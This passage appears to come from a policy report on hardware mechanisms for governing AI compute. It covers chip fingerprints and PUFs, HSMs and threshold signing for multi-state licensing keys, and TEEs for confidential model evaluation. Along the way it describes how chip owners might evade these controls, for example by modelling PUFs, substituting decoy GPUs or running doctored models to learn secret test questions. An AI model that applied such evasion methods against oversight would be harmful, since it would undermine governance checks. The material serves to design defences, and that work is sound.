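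There are 2⁶⁴ possible challenges, but the delays add up, so a model of the whole circuit needs only 65 numbers, one more than the number of stages. An attacker who has seen enough responses can estimate these numbers by machine learning and then predict the rest without the chip. Manufacturers have tried combining the outputs of several arbiter PUFs to make the relationship harder to learn. Yu and Devadas report that a 2015 attack nonetheless succeeded against combinations of more than twenty, using information about which responses were unstable. In newer protocols, the device withholds responses until the server has proved its identity, which limits the data an attacker can collect. *DUFT* (2026) describes an older defence, in which the chip hashes its responses so that outsiders never see the raw ones. The chip must correct errors first, because a single wrong bit would change the entire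 hash.

Optical PUFs have resisted attack better. In *Physical One-Way Functions*, Pappu (2000) shone a laser through a disordered material and turned the resulting speckle pattern into a string of bits. His group's token was made of tiny glass spheres in clear epoxy, whose positions hold about a trillion bits of data, according to MIT News. The challenge is the point and angle at which the laser enters. In *Optical PUFs Reloaded*, Rührmair, Hilgers and colleagues took 100,000 images from each of three similar tokens and tried to predict further images with machine learning, but did no better than guessing. Repeated readings differed by about 6%.

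The apparatus is difficult to build because it has to return the token, laser and camera to exactly the same positions each time. The same researchers built a more compact version without moving parts, but an attacker who had the raw images could use machine learning to predict its responses. The optical design that has best resisted modelling is therefore also the hardest to fit inside a computer.

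### Fingerprinting 24 GPUs

Current AI chips were not designed with a strong PUF for outside verifiers, but software might be able to measure irregularities they already have. Tee and Happel (2026) tried this on Nvidia's H200 in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. They worry that an owner with laboratory equipment could extract a GPU's signing key, give it to a decoy and move the real chip elsewhere. They propose replacing the key with a fingerprint that the verifier records before the chip is sold.

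The program makes the GPU's processing units race to update a shared counter. An H200 contains more than a hundred of these units, all similar. In each round, one thread on each unit waits for a short, pseudo-random time, then reads the counter and adds one to it. The number it reads shows its place in the order. Small differences between GPUs affect this order, and the places from many rounds make up the fingerprint. The verifier supplies a seed that determines the threads and delays, so each new seed should produce a new fingerprint.

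Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s through the cloud marketplace vast.ai and ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, making 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds. For each GPU and seed, they used eight runs as the enrolment record and two as later readings. They measured the distance between two fingerprints by adding up the differences at every position, and assigned each later reading to the GPU with the closest record. The assignments were correct 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). When they took two readings and used whichever matched better, accuracy was 100% (interval 98.5% to 100%). In a separate test with 8 GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

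This is an encouraging result for software that needs no new hardware, but a regulator can't infer from it how the method would perform on a fleet. An error rate of 1.2% would mean 240 misidentified chips in every check of a 20,000-GPU data centre. Even the paired result is statistically compatible with 300 misidentifications. Both figures assume that the error rate stays the same at that scale, but a reading matched against 20,000 records has many more chances of landing near the wrong one.

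A verifier could avoid the search by having each GPU report its identity and checking its fingerprint against that record alone. The verifier would then need a threshold, as in the 128-bit example, and an estimate of how often a wrong chip passes. Tee and Happel instead measured how often the closest of 24 records is the right one. An unenrolled substitute GPU would also have a closest record, so this measure doesn't show how often a wrong chip would pass. Tee and Happel acknowledge that they still need to test more GPUs and seeds, and to find out whether fingerprints survive transport, power cycles, temperature changes and years of use.

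Enrolment also takes time. The verifier can use each seed only once, so daily checks for five years would require 1,825 seeds. With eight runs per seed, as in the study, enrolling each chip would take nearly 12 hours before it is sold. Enrolment for weekly checks would take less than two hours, which seems more feasible.

The fingerprint is not yet a PUF in the strict sense. Rührmair, Devadas and Koushanfar, in *Security based on Physical Unclonability and Disorder*, require that an attacker with physical access be unable to make either a physical or a software clone. Tee and Happel's function takes many challenges, as a strong PUF does, but they did not try to attack it, and they say its security depends on nobody being able to simulate the GPU fast enough. The GPU's internal design is secret, so they improved the program by trial and error, and it is unclear which physical differences the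 fingerprint reflects. Chipmakers commonly switch off defective units. If the fingerprint mostly reflects which units are off, it could be much easier to imitate than one that comes from tiny variations in the transistors.

Tee and Happel suggest developing many different fingerprinting functions, so that an owner who has cracked the known ones still risks being caught by a new one. This would help if the verifier ran the secret functions on each chip before the sale. The verifier would have no record to compare with for a function invented afterwards.

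### Tags for missiles

Arms-control researchers faced a similar problem during the Cold War. The START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union was to limit certain missiles without abolishing them, so inspectors needed to know whether a missile they saw was one of the permitted ones. Tolk's *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components* describes a method from Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory. An inspector paints a patch of clear adhesive mixed with crushed hematite, a shiny iron ore, onto the item. Different particles flash when a lamp lights the patch from different angles. A reader records the patterns, and a computer compares them with earlier images.

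The design follows from four principles of Don Bauder, who began the work at Sandia. He held that a counterfeiter can copy any pattern made to a design, any surface feature and any two-dimensional pattern, however complicated, and that a random pattern with depth is the hardest to copy. Tolk reports that nobody had demonstrated a practical way to copy a properly designed tag. The tag also had to be impossible to move to another missile, so the adhesive had to stick so firmly that trying to peel the tag off would break it into small pieces.

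The United States demonstrated the system to the Soviet delegation in 1989. A contractor then helped develop ten industrial prototypes, which the US Defense Nuclear Agency put into storage (Hill, Dreasei and colleagues, 1994, *Tagging RDT&E*). START adopted a much simpler identifier. Under the U.S. Department of State's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*, the inspected country itself applied a unique production number to each missile for a mobile launcher, or to its canister. The number was easy to copy, but inspectors could read it during visits and compare it with the data the two sides exchanged. A treaty can evidently work with a weak identifier if it also includes other checks.

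Some of the competing tags failed in ways familiar to PUF designers. An ultrasonic tag, which used the internal structure of the missile's casing, rarely matched the wrong item but too often rejected the right one. A tag made of electronic diodes changed too much with temperature. Sandia later modernised the reflective tag, and Merkle, Horak and colleagues (2010), in *Automated Reflective Particle Tag System for Physical Authentication*, tested it 1,543 times. The software failed in 14% of the trials, mostly because it misread the printed label, and verified the tag in all the others. Because they used only three tags, the test shows that readings are repeatable but gives little evidence about whether thousands of tags could all be told apart.

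An owner may object to a tag even if it works well. DeLand, Glaser and colleagues note in *A Fresh Look at the Buddy-Tag Concept* that a country may refuse to have anything attached to its nuclear warheads because of concerns about safety and intrusiveness. Their solution keeps the tag separate from the warhead. Owners of AI servers could raise similar but milder objections.

A reflective tag needs no secret, because an attacker who knows everything about the pattern still has to build it. But the inspector has to be present with a trusted reader, because the owner could send stored photographs of the tag over a network. Such tags are therefore suitable for marking servers or seals that inspectors visit. The International Atomic Energy Agency already builds hard-to-copy identifiers into its seals, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Remote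 checks require a secret key or a strong PUF that resists modelling.

### Fingerprints and the people who keep them

Matching a PUF's response is like matching a human fingerprint. Two prints from the same finger are never quite identical, so the police, like the verifier of a PUF, have to accept some difference and risk the occasional error. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (Karimian, 2026) discusses biometrics and PUFs together for this reason. A PUF inside an AI chip can't be removed and attached to another chip, which is an advantage over a separate secure element.

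A fingerprint on a weapon can connect a person with an act, but a PUF leaves no mark on the models that its chip trains. A perfect match, like a valid certificate, therefore establishes only which chip this is. An owner can also let others use a PUF over a network, as with a secure element.

Both systems, like a chip registry, depend on trustworthy records, but the records for a strong PUF must also stay secret. Yu and Devadas describe servers that store a mathematical model of each arbiter PUF instead of a long list of responses. This saves space, but the model is a software copy of the PUF, so anyone who steals it can impersonate the chip. A stolen list of unused responses is nearly as bad. Strong PUFs are harder to manage in this respect than public-key signatures, because the verifier's records for signatures can be public.

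Optical tags avoid the problem because they can be checked without a secret list. Rührmair explains how a bank could measure the paper fibres in a banknote, sign the measurement, and print the measurement and signature on the note. Anyone with a reader and the bank's public key can then check the note. Two rival states could likewise each photograph a reflective tag and keep their own copy of the photograph.

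With GPU fingerprints, each state could enrol the same chips using its own secret seeds, so neither would have to rely on the other's list. They would have to do this before the chips were delivered, because once a chip is in a data centre, the owner controls the computer that runs the test and could enrol a different GPU under that chip's name.

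## How can several parties control one key? Hardware security modules

A chip's own key identifies one chip, but other keys, such as those that certify new chips or sign firmware, give their holder power over a whole fleet. Several proposals would add a key that signs *operating licences*, limited permissions that a chip needs to keep working at full speed. A state that held this key alone could license a forbidden data centre or shut down a rival's, so parties that distrust each other would want to control it jointly.

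Institutions keep such keys in a hardware security module (HSM). An HSM holds many keys and applies rules about who may use each one, whereas a secure element signs for whatever machine it is connected to. For example, an HSM might require three of seven officers to present smartcards before it signs. It usually logs every use so that auditors can check later. As in a secure element, the keys stay inside the device, and opening it should destroy them.

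### The ceremony for the internet's root key

The best-documented example is the root key of DNSSEC. The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and DNSSEC adds signatures so that a computer can detect forged answers. These signatures form a chain with the root key at the top. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, uses the root key to sign the working keys that the company Verisign uses to sign the root zone, the list of top-level domains such as .org and .jp. ICANN keeps the root key in HSMs at two American sites, one in Virginia and one in California. The HSMs are never connected to a network, so people have to visit them to use the key.

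They do so four times a year. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), from the part of ICANN that manages the root, requires at least nine people for a signing: an administrator, two internal witnesses, two safe controllers, a system administrator and three "crypto officers". The crypto officers are volunteers from the technical internet community who work for neither ICANN nor Verisign. Each site has seven, and any three are enough. A signing goes roughly like this:

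1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign prepares a file with the public keys that need signatures for the next quarter.
2. On the day, the administrator and a witness enter the ceremony room together, because neither may be there alone.
3. One controller opens the safe that contains the HSM. The other opens a second safe, which contains the officers' deposit boxes. Neither controller knows the other's combination.
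4. Each officer's box opens only with the officer's key and the administrator's key together. Inside, in a tamper-evident bag, are the credentials that the HSM needs from that officer.
5. The administrator activates the HSM with three officers' credentials and loads Verisign's file.
6. A Verisign representative whom the participants know reads out the file's hash, in person or by phone, so that everyone can compare it with the hash of the loaded file. Alternatively, the software checks a cryptographic link to Verisign's previous file.
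7. The HSM signs. The administrator copies the signatures to portable media and switches the HSM off, and the equipment and credentials go back into the safes in sealed bags.

One ceremony covers nine consecutive periods of about ten days each. Each signature is valid for 21 days, so consecutive signatures overlap. ICANN streams the ceremony live. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), an account by one of the volunteers, explains that the volunteers never handle the key themselves. They unlock boxes and check seals, and ICANN staff do the signing.

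The HSM contains the complete root key, and the three-of-seven rule is a setting in the HSM, so someone who extracted the key could ignore the rule. For the backups, IANA encrypts copies of the root key under a second key and splits that second key into seven shares. Seven other volunteers keep these shares in bank deposit boxes or similar places, and any five are enough to rebuild the second key.

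### Splitting a secret between three parties

This kind of splitting is called *secret sharing*, and Adi Shamir's method from 1979 needs little more than a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three parties should be able to recover it. All arithmetic is modulo 11, meaning that only the remainder after division by 11 counts. Someone picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. The shares are three points on it:

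- f(1) = 10 for party 1;
- f(2) = 13, which is 2 modulo 11, for party 2; and
- f(3) = 16, which is 5 modulo 11, for party 3.

The secret is the line's value at x = 0. Parties 1 and 2 subtract their shares to get the slope, 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from party 1's share gives 10 − 3 = 7. Parties 2 and 3 get the slope 5 − 2 = 3, and going back two steps from party 2's share gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is also 7 modulo 11. Parties 1 and 3 are two steps apart, and their shares differ by 5 − 10 = −5, which is 6 modulo 11, so the slope is 6/2 = 3 and the secret is again 10 − 3 = 7.

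A single share reveals nothing about the secret. Party 1 knows that the line passes through 10 at x = 1, but exactly one slope fits each of the eleven possible secrets. Real systems use a prime with dozens of digits instead of 11. To require five shares, they replace the line with a curve that has terms up to x⁴, which takes five points to determine.

This is a good way for one institution to protect a backup, but it works badly between rivals. Whoever draws the line knows the secret, and so does whoever collects the shares. If two states rebuilt a licensing key to sign one licence, the machine that rebuilt it could keep a copy and later sign more licences without either state.

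### Signing without assembling the key

*Threshold signing* avoids this by letting the parties combine partial signatures instead of shares. It works because the secret is a weighted sum of the shares. For parties 1 and 2, the secret is twice the first share minus the second: 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11.

Some signature schemes use the private key in an equally simple way. In a Schnorr signature, the signer picks a random number *k* and computes *z* = *k* + *c*·*sk*, where *sk* is the private key and *c* is a hash that depends on the message. Suppose *c* is 4. Party 1 picks the random number 5 and computes 5 + 4 × (2 × 10) = 85, which is 8 modulo 11. Party 2 picks 9 and computes 9 + 4 × (−2) = 1. The results add up to 9. The combined random number is 5 + 9 = 14, which is 3. A signer who used it with the whole key would compute 3 + 4 × 7 = 31, which is also 9. The parties therefore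 produce the same signature without revealing their shares, because the random numbers mask them.

The full protocol has to prevent the signers from cheating each other. In the version *Topos* (2022) describes, each signer has two single-use random numbers and publishes commitments to them before anyone computes a partial signature. If the group excludes a participant, it retries without them and gives up if too few remain.

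The parties can also create the key without anyone ever knowing it. Each party draws a random line, keeps one point on it and sends one to every other party. Each then adds up the points it holds. The totals lie on a new line, the sum of all the others, and no party knows its value at zero, which is the key. Each state can then keep its share on its own territory, in a make of HSM it trusts. The internet's root key lacks this protection. Both its sites are in the United States, and the APNIC volunteer worries that government action could keep out volunteers from other regions.

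A simpler option is for each state to sign with its own ordinary key and for the chip to count the signatures. Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for updating the firmware of flexHEG devices this way. The device hashes the update, skips unknown and repeated signers, and accepts the update once it has *k* valid signatures. The required number could depend on the decision, with a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller majority for changing a parameter within a set range.

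Having each party sign separately also avoids assembling a key, and it shows who approved. A threshold signature usually looks the same whichever parties produced it, which is a problem if states later dispute who permitted what. The main advantage of a threshold signature is that the chip needs to store only one public key and check one signature, however many parties there are.

### Three things that states might sign

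The most direct application of shared key control is an operating licence for AI chips. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small circuits into each chip, each of which would need a new licence at regular intervals. Anyone who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licences, and destroying every copy of the key would permanently disable the chips. Petrie therefore recommends HSMs, a quorum of independent parties, encrypted backups in several places, and different keys for different batches of chips.

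Nobody could hold a ceremony for every licence. Petrie's estimate assumes a million chips with a thousand circuits each and two licences per circuit per day, which comes to two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. People would probably have to approve a list of permitted chips periodically, and the parties' HSMs would then sign automatically for any chip on the list. The software that reads the list would need as much protection as the key, because an attacker who could add chips to the list could get licences for them without stealing the key.

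Approving a large training run is rarer, so it suits a ceremony better. Petrie and colleagues suggest that flexHEG devices could block such a run until several states had signed their approval. In practice the states would sign the hash of a document describing the run, so the safeguard depends heavily on whether that description is true.

It would help if each signatory vouched for something it had checked itself. *Supporting Multiparty Signing over Named Data Networking* (2021) gives the example of a solar plant where a firmware update needs three signatures. The manufacturer's quality department certifies that the update is ready for release, the operators confirm that they know the equipment will be offline, and the owner accepts the possible loss of production. For a training run, one signatory could vouch for safety tests on the previous model and another for the declared compute. If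 all of them relied on the developer's description, three signatures would be hardly better evidence than one. The root ceremony has a similar weakness, because reading out the hash shows that the file came from Verisign but not that Verisign put the right keys in it.

States could also share control of the key to a model's encrypted weights. Petrie and colleagues propose encrypting weights so that only particular flexHEG devices can decrypt them. With *threshold decryption*, each party contributes a partial result, as in threshold signing, and a device that receives enough of them can read the weights. A mistake is harder to correct than with a licence, which the signatories can decline to renew. The parties cannot take back a decrypted copy of the weights once somebody has it, so they should release the weights only to hardware that keeps the decrypted copy inside.

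### When a signature does not come

In autumn 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) could not decrypt the result of its own election. Three trustees each held part of the key, and the rules required all three parts. One trustee irretrievably lost his, according to the association's statement, quoted in Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The association had to run the election again (IACR, 2025). The rule was meant to stop any two trustees from colluding to read individual votes, which the cryptographers evidently considered a much bigger risk than locking themselves out, according to heise online's *WTF*. Future elections will need only two of the three parts, NDTV reports.

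If a decision needs *k* of *n* keys, then *k* dishonest holders can misuse the system, and *n* − *k* + 1 absent or unwilling holders can block it. The two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so making misuse harder makes blocking easier. With the root key's crypto officers, it takes three to misuse and five to block. With the recovery shares, it takes five to misuse and three to block.

For three states A, B and C, the main rules work out as follows.

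| Rule | One state refuses | One state loses its key or disappears | Someone coerces one state into signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three must sign | Nothing passes | Nothing passes until the parties replace the key | Either of the other two can still block |
| Any two must sign | The other two can go ahead | The other two must agree on everything | The coercer needs one more signature |
| A must sign, plus B or C | A can stop everything; B or C alone cannot | Losing A stops everything; losing B gives C a veto as well | With A's signature, the coercer still needs B or C; with B's or C's, the coercer still needs A |

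Coercion can also be used to block a signature. A rule that requires every state to sign is the most vulnerable to this, because pressure on any one state is enough. A chip that receives no licence cannot distinguish a refusal from a lost key or a broken connection. Petrie suggests making licences valid for several days, which gives people time to find the cause.

The effect of a veto also depends on what happens when a party refuses to sign. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) starts from a rule that every approver, probably a major state or bloc, must sign any change to the rules on flexHEG devices. The state least worried about risk can then block new restrictions, because the old rules stay in force until every approver signs. If the chips instead need a unanimously signed licence to keep running, the most cautious state can stop them by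 refusing to sign.

The same proposal would make each version of the rules expire, perhaps after three months, so that nobody could keep using an old one. But each renewal would then be an opportunity for blackmail, because a state that had secretly bypassed the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign and shut down everyone else's. The proposal would therefore let a fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the current version.

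Extensions create a further problem if they need only a few signatures. All the states might agree on stricter rules, and then one or two of them might secretly sign an extension of the old rules for their own data centres. The devices there could not detect that a newer version existed. As one remedy, each state could keep its signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs and cannot issue two conflicting approvals. Something like an HSM could do this, but the proposal leaves the details to further research.

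Majority voting would let states act without unanimous agreement, but a state with *n* − *k* votes or fewer could not block a decision on its own. The others could, for example, pass a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly in that state. Major states would probably insist on a veto for this reason, and smaller ones might have to share a seat. Alternatively, a licence could require only one state's signature. All the states would then have to agree to shut down somebody's chips, which would protect owners from abuse, but a single lenient state could license anyone.

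I find no rule here that works well in every case, and a fallback may matter more than the exact threshold.

A flexHEG device whose rules had expired could revert to a "baseline ruleset" that always permits small computations, so a deadlock would not stop all computation. According to the same proposal, this fallback would be technically very challenging in early versions.

### Safes, notaries and missile crews

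People often compare a shared key to a safe with several locks, and the root ceremony uses real safes. In February 2020 one of them would not open, and IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) announced a delay. According to APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), a locksmith spent two days drilling. The ceremony took place three days late. The IACR had no such remedy, because a key split into shares cannot be recovered without enough of them. Anyone who opens a safe can also take what is inside, whereas an HSM lets the officers use a key without taking it away.

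Weeks later the pandemic kept the volunteers at home, so IANA considered borrowing their deposit-box keys or drilling the boxes open. Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that using the credentials without their holders would "shatter confidence" in the system. But without a ceremony, DNSSEC checks would have started to fail in July, according to Domain Incite (2020). In the end, four volunteers sent in their keys and staff stood in for them (Digital Watch, *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony*, 2020). The plan was to produce signatures for nine months instead of three, in case the next ceremony was disrupted too (The Register, 2020).

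The volunteers had agreed to this, and the public knew about it. But an HSM checks credentials, and it would have accepted the same ones if somebody had taken them by force. In many countries, a notary checks the signer's identity and can also refuse to proceed if the signer seems confused or under pressure. Witnesses and cameras provide some of this protection at the root ceremony, but nobody witnesses each signature when an HSM signs thousands of licences a second.

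The two-person rule for nuclear weapons requires two authorised people to be present so that neither can act alone. IANA has a similar rule for the ceremony room. However, the two members of a missile crew serve under one command, which can replace either of them if they refuse an order. Rival states have no common superior, so if one refuses to sign, the others can only negotiate or do without its signature. The crew confirms that an order is genuine, but someone else judges whether it is wise. Similarly, a quorum shows only that the required keys were used to approve a particular message, not what the key holders believed or what pressure they were under.

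### What exists, and how the signatories could change

HSMs, key ceremonies and threshold signatures are all in use or well understood, but there is not yet an AI chip that they can control. Ansari cites one assessment that found no functional prototypes of on-chip governance mechanisms, and another that estimated leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them, plus four more years to deploy them widely. The multi-state approval schemes exist as designs and pseudocode.

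Such a system would also have to outlast its first keys and signatories. ICANN recently replaced the internet's root key, partly because of its hardware. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) notes that HSMs certified under older standards were becoming harder to get, and ICANN says that moving to new HSMs made a new key necessary. It published the new key in January 2025, and the servers that check signatures could adopt it automatically after observing it for 30 days. ICANN switched to the new key on 11 October 2026, and the old one is due to be revoked in January 2027, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026).

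Petrie's off-switch could not follow this example, because the factory would build the public key into the chip's circuits to prevent tampering. With a threshold key, the parties could issue new shares to a new group of signatories without changing the chip. But they would have to trust the old group to destroy its shares, because anyone who held enough of the old shares could still sign. FlexHEG devices would be more adaptable, because an update could change the list of approvers, but the current approvers would have to sign that update. If approval had to be unanimous, the state that the others wanted to remove would have to sign too.

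## What can a chip prove about the software it runs? Trusted execution environments

Even after states jointly sign an operating licence for a data centre's chips, the owner could load a different model from the declared one or leave out a safety filter. A trusted execution environment (TEE) offers a partial check, because it can attest to what the processor loaded and isolate it from the machine's operator. Cloud companies sell the technique as *confidential computing*, mostly to customers who run sensitive programs on other people's machines.

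### How the processor keeps its operator out

On an ordinary cloud server, the operator's *hypervisor*, the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, can read the memory of all of them. A processor with a TEE prevents this through *memory isolation*. Its circuits check each attempt to access protected memory and block those from outside the TEE. ARM's TrustZone, for example, divides memory into two "worlds" and keeps ordinary programs out of the secure one.

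Most of a computer's memory is on separate chips, where these circuits cannot stop someone from tapping the wires. Many TEEs therefore add *memory encryption*. The processor encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back, with a key that no software can read. The hypervisor still decides where in memory the data goes, but it sees the data only as ciphertext. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) points out that the hypervisor can still see which locations the program uses and when, and such patterns can give away secrets.

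Both protections would work just as well for a malicious program, so the user also needs the start-up measurements. In a *measured launch*, the processor combines them in a special register *R*, which it updates before each component starts:

*R*(new) = H(*R*(old) ‖ H(component))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. Software can add to the register in this way but cannot set it to a value of its choice. A malicious component cannot erase its own entry, because the processor records each component before running it. A verifier who knows which components should have loaded, and in what order, can calculate the expected final value and compare it with the register's.

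The signed report contains the final value and the version of the processor's firmware. The program inside the TEE generates a key pair and puts a hash of the public key in the report. Without that hash, the operator could send the user a genuine report with the operator's own public key, and then read everything the user encrypts with that key.

### One program or a whole virtual machine

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect a single application, in an area called an *enclave*. The operating system stays outside, so a reviewer has relatively little code to read. But programmers have to write the application specially, because it cannot rely on the untrusted operating system. Early versions of SGX also had very little protected memory.

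Newer technologies, Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect an entire virtual machine with its own operating system. Existing software runs in such a *confidential virtual machine* with few changes, and Google, Microsoft and Tencent rent them out. But the protected area now includes the operating system. An attacker who finds a vulnerability in its kernel, the core that controls everything else, can switch off checks that the launch measurement recorded as present.

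Designers limit this risk by removing whatever software they can. Gloria Z describes images that contain only a kernel, a start-up program and the application, with no remote login, package installer or Bluetooth driver. They would like to remove the kernel too, but the GPU needs a driver, which needs a kernel.

### A question on its way to the model

An AI service also has to protect data on the GPU, which has its own memory and firmware. Nvidia introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how a confidential virtual machine and a GPU set up a protected connection. For example, when a user sends a question to a proprietary model on a rented server, the first four steps happen before the question arrives.

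1. The operator starts the virtual machine and assigns it a GPU. The CPU measures the virtual machine, and the GPU checks Nvidia's signature on its own firmware.
2. Nvidia's driver, inside the virtual machine, and the GPU's firmware agree on a secret key. They use a Diffie–Hellman exchange, a method that works even if the operator records every message.
3. The virtual machine checks the GPU's attestation. Programs can run on the GPU only if the check succeeds.
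4. The model's weights are still encrypted on the operator's disk. A *key broker*, a program that acts for the model's owner, checks the attestation and NVIDIA has it release the decryption key into protected memory only then.
5. The user's phone checks the attestation as well. It encrypts the question so that only the virtual machine can read it.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the question. The GPU cannot reach into its protected memory, so the driver encrypts the question again with the key from step 2. It places the result in a *bounce buffer*, a piece of ordinary memory open to both.
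7. The GPU copies the question into its own protected memory, decrypts it and runs the model. The answer returns by the same route.

The CPU and GPU encrypt each message between them using the next value of a counter, so the same text produces a different ciphertext every time. A tag on the message lets the receiver detect changes. The receiver relies on its own counter, so decryption fails if the operator records a message and sends it again. In confidential mode the GPU also disables its debugging port and gives the server's remote-management controller little more than data about the card's health. When the virtual machine shuts down, the temporary keys disappear.

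Nvidia excludes denial of service from these protections, since an operator can always cut the power. It also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, which is a much larger gap if the operator is a state.

The extra copying and encryption slow the system somewhat. On systems with suitable CPUs and GPUs, the hardware can encrypt the connection directly, without the bounce buffer. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* reports performance of up to 98% of an unprotected system's. NVIDIA also found minimal overhead across different loads and text lengths when it tested the language model Qwen 3.5 on Blackwell GPUs. Zero-knowledge proofs, by comparison, slow a model down by several orders of magnitude.

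### From one GPU to a rack

A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on a standard H100. Larger models need many GPUs, which exchange data constantly over Nvidia's fast NVLink connections. A TEE that covered only one GPU would be of little use to a frontier developer. Nvidia has extended the protection to multiple GPUs, though older descriptions of the technology often give the single-GPU limit as its main weakness.

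| Generation | Largest group with protection | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Eight GPUs and four switches in one virtual machine | Not encrypted in this mode |
| Blackwell | Eight GPUs in one virtual machine; support for 72-GPU racks followed in October 2026 | Encrypted in the eight-GPU mode |
| Rubin | A rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Encrypted |

In Hopper's eight-GPU mode, NVIDIA left NVLink traffic unencrypted to improve performance, though attestation covers the GPUs and the switches. The Blackwell protection arrived in stages. In August 2025, release notes (NVIDIA, 2025) listed only single-GPU modes for Blackwell, while Nertney and Mandakolathur described the eight-GPU design that same month. NVIDIA now describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack as a single security domain that includes the processors and the connections between them.

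In October 2026 Nvidia also introduced Confidential Bare Metal, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). It lets a model developer run its own software on a dedicated server in someone else's data centre, without a virtual machine in between. The same announcement extended support to Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks. Confidential Bare Metal helps a developer that worries about its cloud provider more than a regulator that worries about the developer, because the developer chooses the software. The regulator has to request reports itself and compare them with hashes it has approved.

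Checking a rack is also more complicated than checking a chip. One of the new challenges is attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as a single trusted system, according to an Nvidia talk listed by CC Summit (2026). Every part needs a valid report, and the verifier has to know that the parts belong together. A data centre with 20,000 GPUs would fill 278 such racks, and a large training run would also send data between racks. Nvidia mentions a solution for several connected machines, so attestation need not be limited to a single rack.

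### Secret questions for a secret model

A TEE could help when two parties each have information they will not share with the other. Suppose a government institute wants to test whether a company's unreleased model gives dangerous help with biology. The company will not hand over the model's weights, and the institute will not hand over its questions because the company could train the model to refuse only those. With a TEE, they could proceed as follows.

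1. Both sides agree on a short evaluation program. Each reads the source code, builds the program and notes its hash.
2. The operator starts the program in a confidential virtual machine with as many GPUs as the model needs. Each side sends its own nonce and checks the attestation.
3. The company's key broker releases the key to the weights. The institute releases the key to the questions in the same way.
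4. The program puts the questions to the model, marks the answers and signs a statement with three items: the score, a hash of the weights and a hash of the question set.
5. The statement leaves the virtual machine, which then shuts down.

If the test has 500 questions, the score can take 501 values, so it conveys at most about nine bits of information. The weights in the 70-billion-parameter example contain more than a trillion bits, so the institute cannot steal them through the score.

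The company could still learn about the questions by running the test repeatedly with doctored models. The score of a model that always picks answer A would reveal how many correct answers are A. If a model answered only questions that mention smallpox, any score above zero would show that the test covers smallpox. The two sides should therefore limit the number of runs and fix the hash of the weights before the institute releases its questions. The operator can also see how long the run takes, so the program should finish after a set time whatever the model does.

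A good score has limited value if the company then sells a different model. The virtual machine that serves customers could also report a hash of its weights, and the institute could check that it matches the hash of the tested model. Bursell's *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* describes a longer chain of attestations. A TEE attests to a training run, including its data, and the developer attaches the resulting certificate to the finished model. A second TEE attests to the system that answers users. In principle, a user can then trace an answer back to the training data, although the certificates do not show whether the data were good.

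The evaluation program has a role like that of an escrow agent, who holds valuable items for two parties and releases them only on agreed conditions. Dyer, Femrite and colleagues (2024), in *Cryptographically Assured Information Flow*, build this idea into a proposed processor, which provides "logging and confidential escrow". The processor identifies each protected program by the hash of its code and offers four special instructions:

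- *attest* lets a program record itself as the source of some data;
- *check* lets any other program confirm that record;
- *protect* stores data for one named recipient program; and
- *retrieve* returns the data, but only to that recipient, and only if the recipient correctly names the source.

In the biology test, a program that receives the questions could store them so that only the marking program could read them. If the company changed even one byte of the marking program, the program's hash would change and the processor would not release the questions to it. Existing TEEs give each enclave a secret key, and if an enclave leaked its key, others could forge its records. In the MITRE design, the hardware makes the records itself and never gives the enclave that key.

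The processor checks only hashes, so it cannot notice that something looks wrong and refuse to release the goods, as a human escrow agent could. It would give the questions to a marking program that both sides had approved, even if a bug in the program printed every question on the operator's screen. Fixing the bug would change the program's hash, so the fixed program could not retrieve the stored questions. Somebody would have to store them again for the fixed program, or the old program would have to pass them on.

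An early demonstration used a TEE to lease a model rather than test one. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes how the non-profit and the start-up Mithril Security placed a model in an Intel SGX enclave on the borrower's own machine. The borrower could use the model but not copy its weights. The owner received usage figures from the enclave and had an off-switch that the borrower could not remove. The two organisations suggested that a country could lease powerful models to its allies this way.

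They also acknowledged that the system was not ready for use, because it ran slowly on CPUs and needed defences against known hardware attacks. Confidential GPUs have since solved much of the speed problem. If the off-switch relies on a shutdown message, a borrower could block it by unplugging the network. It is safer for the enclave to stop unless it regularly receives a new permission, like a chip with an operating licence.

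### Private AI services already in use

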